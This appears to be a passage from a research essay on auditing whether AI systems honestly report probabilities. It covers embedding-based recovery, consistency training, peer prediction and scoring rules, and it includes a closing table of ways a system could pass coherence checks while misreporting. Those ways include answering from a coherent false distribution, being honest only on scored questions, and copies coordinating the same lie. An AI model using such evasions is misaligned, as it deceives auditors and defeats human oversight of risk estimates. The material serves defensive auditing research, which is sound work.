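In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to recover coherent probabilities from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a question. The questions were about dice, such as how likely eight rolls of a ten-sided die are to add up to more than 15. They trained a small network to compress each embedding into a few variables and rebuild the embedding from those variables. They then trained it to rebuild the embedding of the opposite question ("15 or less") when the sign of one variable was reversed. They interpreted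 that variable as the log-odds of the event, because reversing the sign of log-odds turns a probability P into 1 − P.

The table shows results for the open model Gemma 2 9B on 480 new dice questions. The gap is how far, on average, the probabilities of an event and its complement are from summing to one.

| Source of the probability | Gap | Correlation with the true probability | Mean squared error |
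|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then rescaled so that each pair adds up to one | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. Rescaling each pair of stated numbers made them even more coherent than the recovered ones. The researchers also built the negation rule into the training, so some of the coherence may come from their method. The study therefore doesn't show that the model had coherent beliefs it failed to report, though it does show that embeddings contain usable information about probability, at least for dice.

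The experiment also shares a limitation with contrast-consistent search, which can pick up the opinions of a simulated person. If a model represented both an honest probability and a false one it planned to report, each could satisfy the negation rule. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a model that had a reason to misreport.

Another approach is to train a model's reports to match its own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses 100 imaginary coins, each with a different chance of landing heads. A model learns to write sequences of flips for a named coin, and the researchers also ask it for that coin's chance of heads. The training reward is the logarithm of the probability of the flips, given the stated chance. The model earns the highest reward when it states the frequency it produces, so its report is scored against its own behaviour instead of a real-world outcome.

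An auditor could ask a model to write many imagined futures, then compare how often a disaster occurs in them with the probability the model states. This would give the auditor something to check the stated probability against, even when the real outcome will never be known. But the model also writes the imagined futures, so a model that hides a danger in its stated probabilities can leave it out of the futures too.

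Training for consistency may even strengthen false answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven methods for making a model's answers more consistent. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how it is scored, and the best of them did so in about 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

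Their explanation is that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the wording or the sample, and reinforces stable ones. For example, suppose a developer samples three answers to each question and trains the model on the majority answer. If 30% of the model's answers are false, the majority will be false about 22% of the time, so the training would make the model more honest. If 70% are false, the majority will be false about 78% of the time, and the training would make the model less honest.

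Africa and Mani's further tests suggest that this is only part of the mechanism. Training a model on its own output, without selecting the more consistent answers, accounted for much of the improvement on unstable faults. None of the faults was a misreported probability, so the result may not apply to those. But the risk matters to auditors, because stable false answers are the kind a coherence audit is least likely to catch.

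### Questions that a system cannot prepare for

The usual defence is to keep the checks secret and generate new ones for each audit, so that a system can't repair only the relations it predicts will be checked. After seeing some of the answers, the auditor can also use the linear program to choose the next question, by finding a comparison that those answers imply but the system hasn't yet made.

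Repairing answers by brute force until they pass every check is expensive. Paleka and colleagues estimate that using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and that four levels of repeated repair would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. But a system that answers from a single probability distribution doesn't need any repairs. Although twenty yes-or-no claims have about a million combinations of true and false, 39 numbers can define a distribution over all of them if each claim depends directly on only one other. A large or secret audit is therefore good at detecting answers that were repaired to pass the checks, but poor at detecting a system that answers from a complete, false set of beliefs.

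An adversarial question-writer could make the checks even harder to pass. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an agent that looks for checks the forecaster will fail, and Andrews suggests a second model that proposes new problems based on earlier results. Neither has tested the idea. Such a question-writer should find weak spots faster than random questions do, but it can't find a contradiction in coherent answers.

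The question-writer could also produce false alarms. The frequentist metric's threshold allows an honest but noisy forecaster to fail about 1% of checks, so a question-writer that searched through 1,000 checks would find about ten failures. It might also find ambiguous wording that makes compatible answers look contradictory. The auditor should repeat every failed check in fresh sessions, and a person should read the questions. The results should stay out of training, because a model trained against the question-writer will learn to pass its questions.

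### Linked questions and independent models

Fresh questions can't expose a coherent misreport, so an auditor also needs evidence from outside the system, such as the outcomes of linked questions that resolve sooner. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a language model on real events after their outcomes are known, using a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. This score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes understated dangers more heavily. If a system believes an event has an 8% chance and reports 2%, its expected score gets about 5% worse under the Brier rule and about 19% worse under the logarithmic rule.

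This gives the system a reason to be honest only on questions it expects someone to score. The auditor can make that boundary easier to see by asking about the same danger with different deadlines. Suppose a system honestly estimates that a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, which is about 0.4% by the end of 2030 and 7% by the end of 2100. If it reports 0.4% for 2030 and 2% for 2100, its answers imply that the yearly risk falls by more than three quarters after 2030. The answers are coherent, and the system may have a good explanation, but the auditor now knows to ask why the risk falls. A system could avoid the sudden drop by lowering its yearly estimate gradually, though this would make its forecasts for the early deadlines slightly worse. Because such events are rare, it would take far too long to detect the difference from the early outcomes.

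The auditor can also put the same questions to models from other developers. If one model reports 2% for a disaster and ten others report about 8%, that model deserves a closer look. The comparison works best when the models had different training data and nobody could have given them the same false story. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, since they learn from many of the same texts. Among the answers on extinction that Kauk collected, a model that believed 10% could report 5% without standing out. An honest model with an unusual but correct view would also look suspicious.

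### Rewarding models for predicting each other

Peer prediction turns comparisons between models into a scoring method that needs no outcomes. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

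ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer less surprising. Every model takes turns as source and target, and the expert earns its own reward for accurate probabilities.

Suppose two models each judge privately whether a danger is high or low. Each judgement is equally likely, and the two agree 80% of the time. The expert knows this and assumes that both models are honest. The source's average scores are then:

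| What the models do | Average score of the source |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.19 |
| The source always says "low", the target is honest | −0.22 |
| The source reverses its judgement, the target is honest | −0.64 |
| Both reverse their judgements | 0.19 |
| Both always say "low" | 0.47 |

A model that lies alone does worse than if it had been honest, and so does one that gives an uninformative answer. Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem that generalizes this. If all the models and experts start from the same probabilities, no participant can gain on average by being the only one to abandon honesty, and no other stable arrangement leaves participants better off. They prove an approximate version of the first claim for models with different starting probabilities, if the group is large and varied enough.

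Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful, and trained it further on answers scored by peer prediction. It recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They also compared peer prediction with the common practice of having one model judge another's answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. The researchers used questions with known answers so that they could measure truthfulness.

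The last two rows of the table show the main weakness. If both models reverse their judgements, they score exactly as well as honest ones. If both always say "low", they do better until the expert learns to expect it and the score falls to zero. The theorem covers the case where one participant changes its strategy alone, so it doesn't rule out coordinated lies. Coordination is a serious concern with AI systems because copies of one model are likely to lie in the same way without communicating.

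Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method for questions that will never resolve. Each forecaster predicts the typical forecast of a separate group and is scored on how close the prediction is. Forecasters who expect the other group to be well informed and honest have a reason to work out what the evidence supports, but also a reason to repeat a familiar number. A model that assigns extinction a 25% chance, but has learned that other models usually answer 10%, will score best by answering 10%. The method therefore rewards honesty only when forecasters expect others to share their view.

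### Ways to pass and how to respond

| How the system passes | Checks it can pass | Most useful countermeasure | Weak point of the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% to everything | Seven of the ten numerical checks | Conditional chains, sets of alternatives and resolved questions | The system may give empty answers only to unscorable questions |
| Calls every pair equally likely | Ordinal checks that ignore ties | Forced choices and a count of ties | A fixed rule can also produce strict rankings |
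| Follows a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order | All unconditional ordinal checks | Renamed outcomes and comparisons with obvious answers | The system may apply the rule only where no answer is obvious |
| Repairs its answers to known checks | The checks it repairs, and sometimes others | Secret and newly generated checks | A single false distribution needs no repair |
| Sees all the questions together | Nearly all checks on those questions | Separate sessions without shared memory | The system may work out the same distribution each time |
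| Has had training for coherence | Checks like those used in training | New kinds of check, and accuracy on resolved questions | Stable false answers may survive the training |
| Answers from a false distribution | Every coherence check | Linked questions that resolve, independent models and peer prediction | The system may be honest only when scored, and similar models may share the same error or lie |
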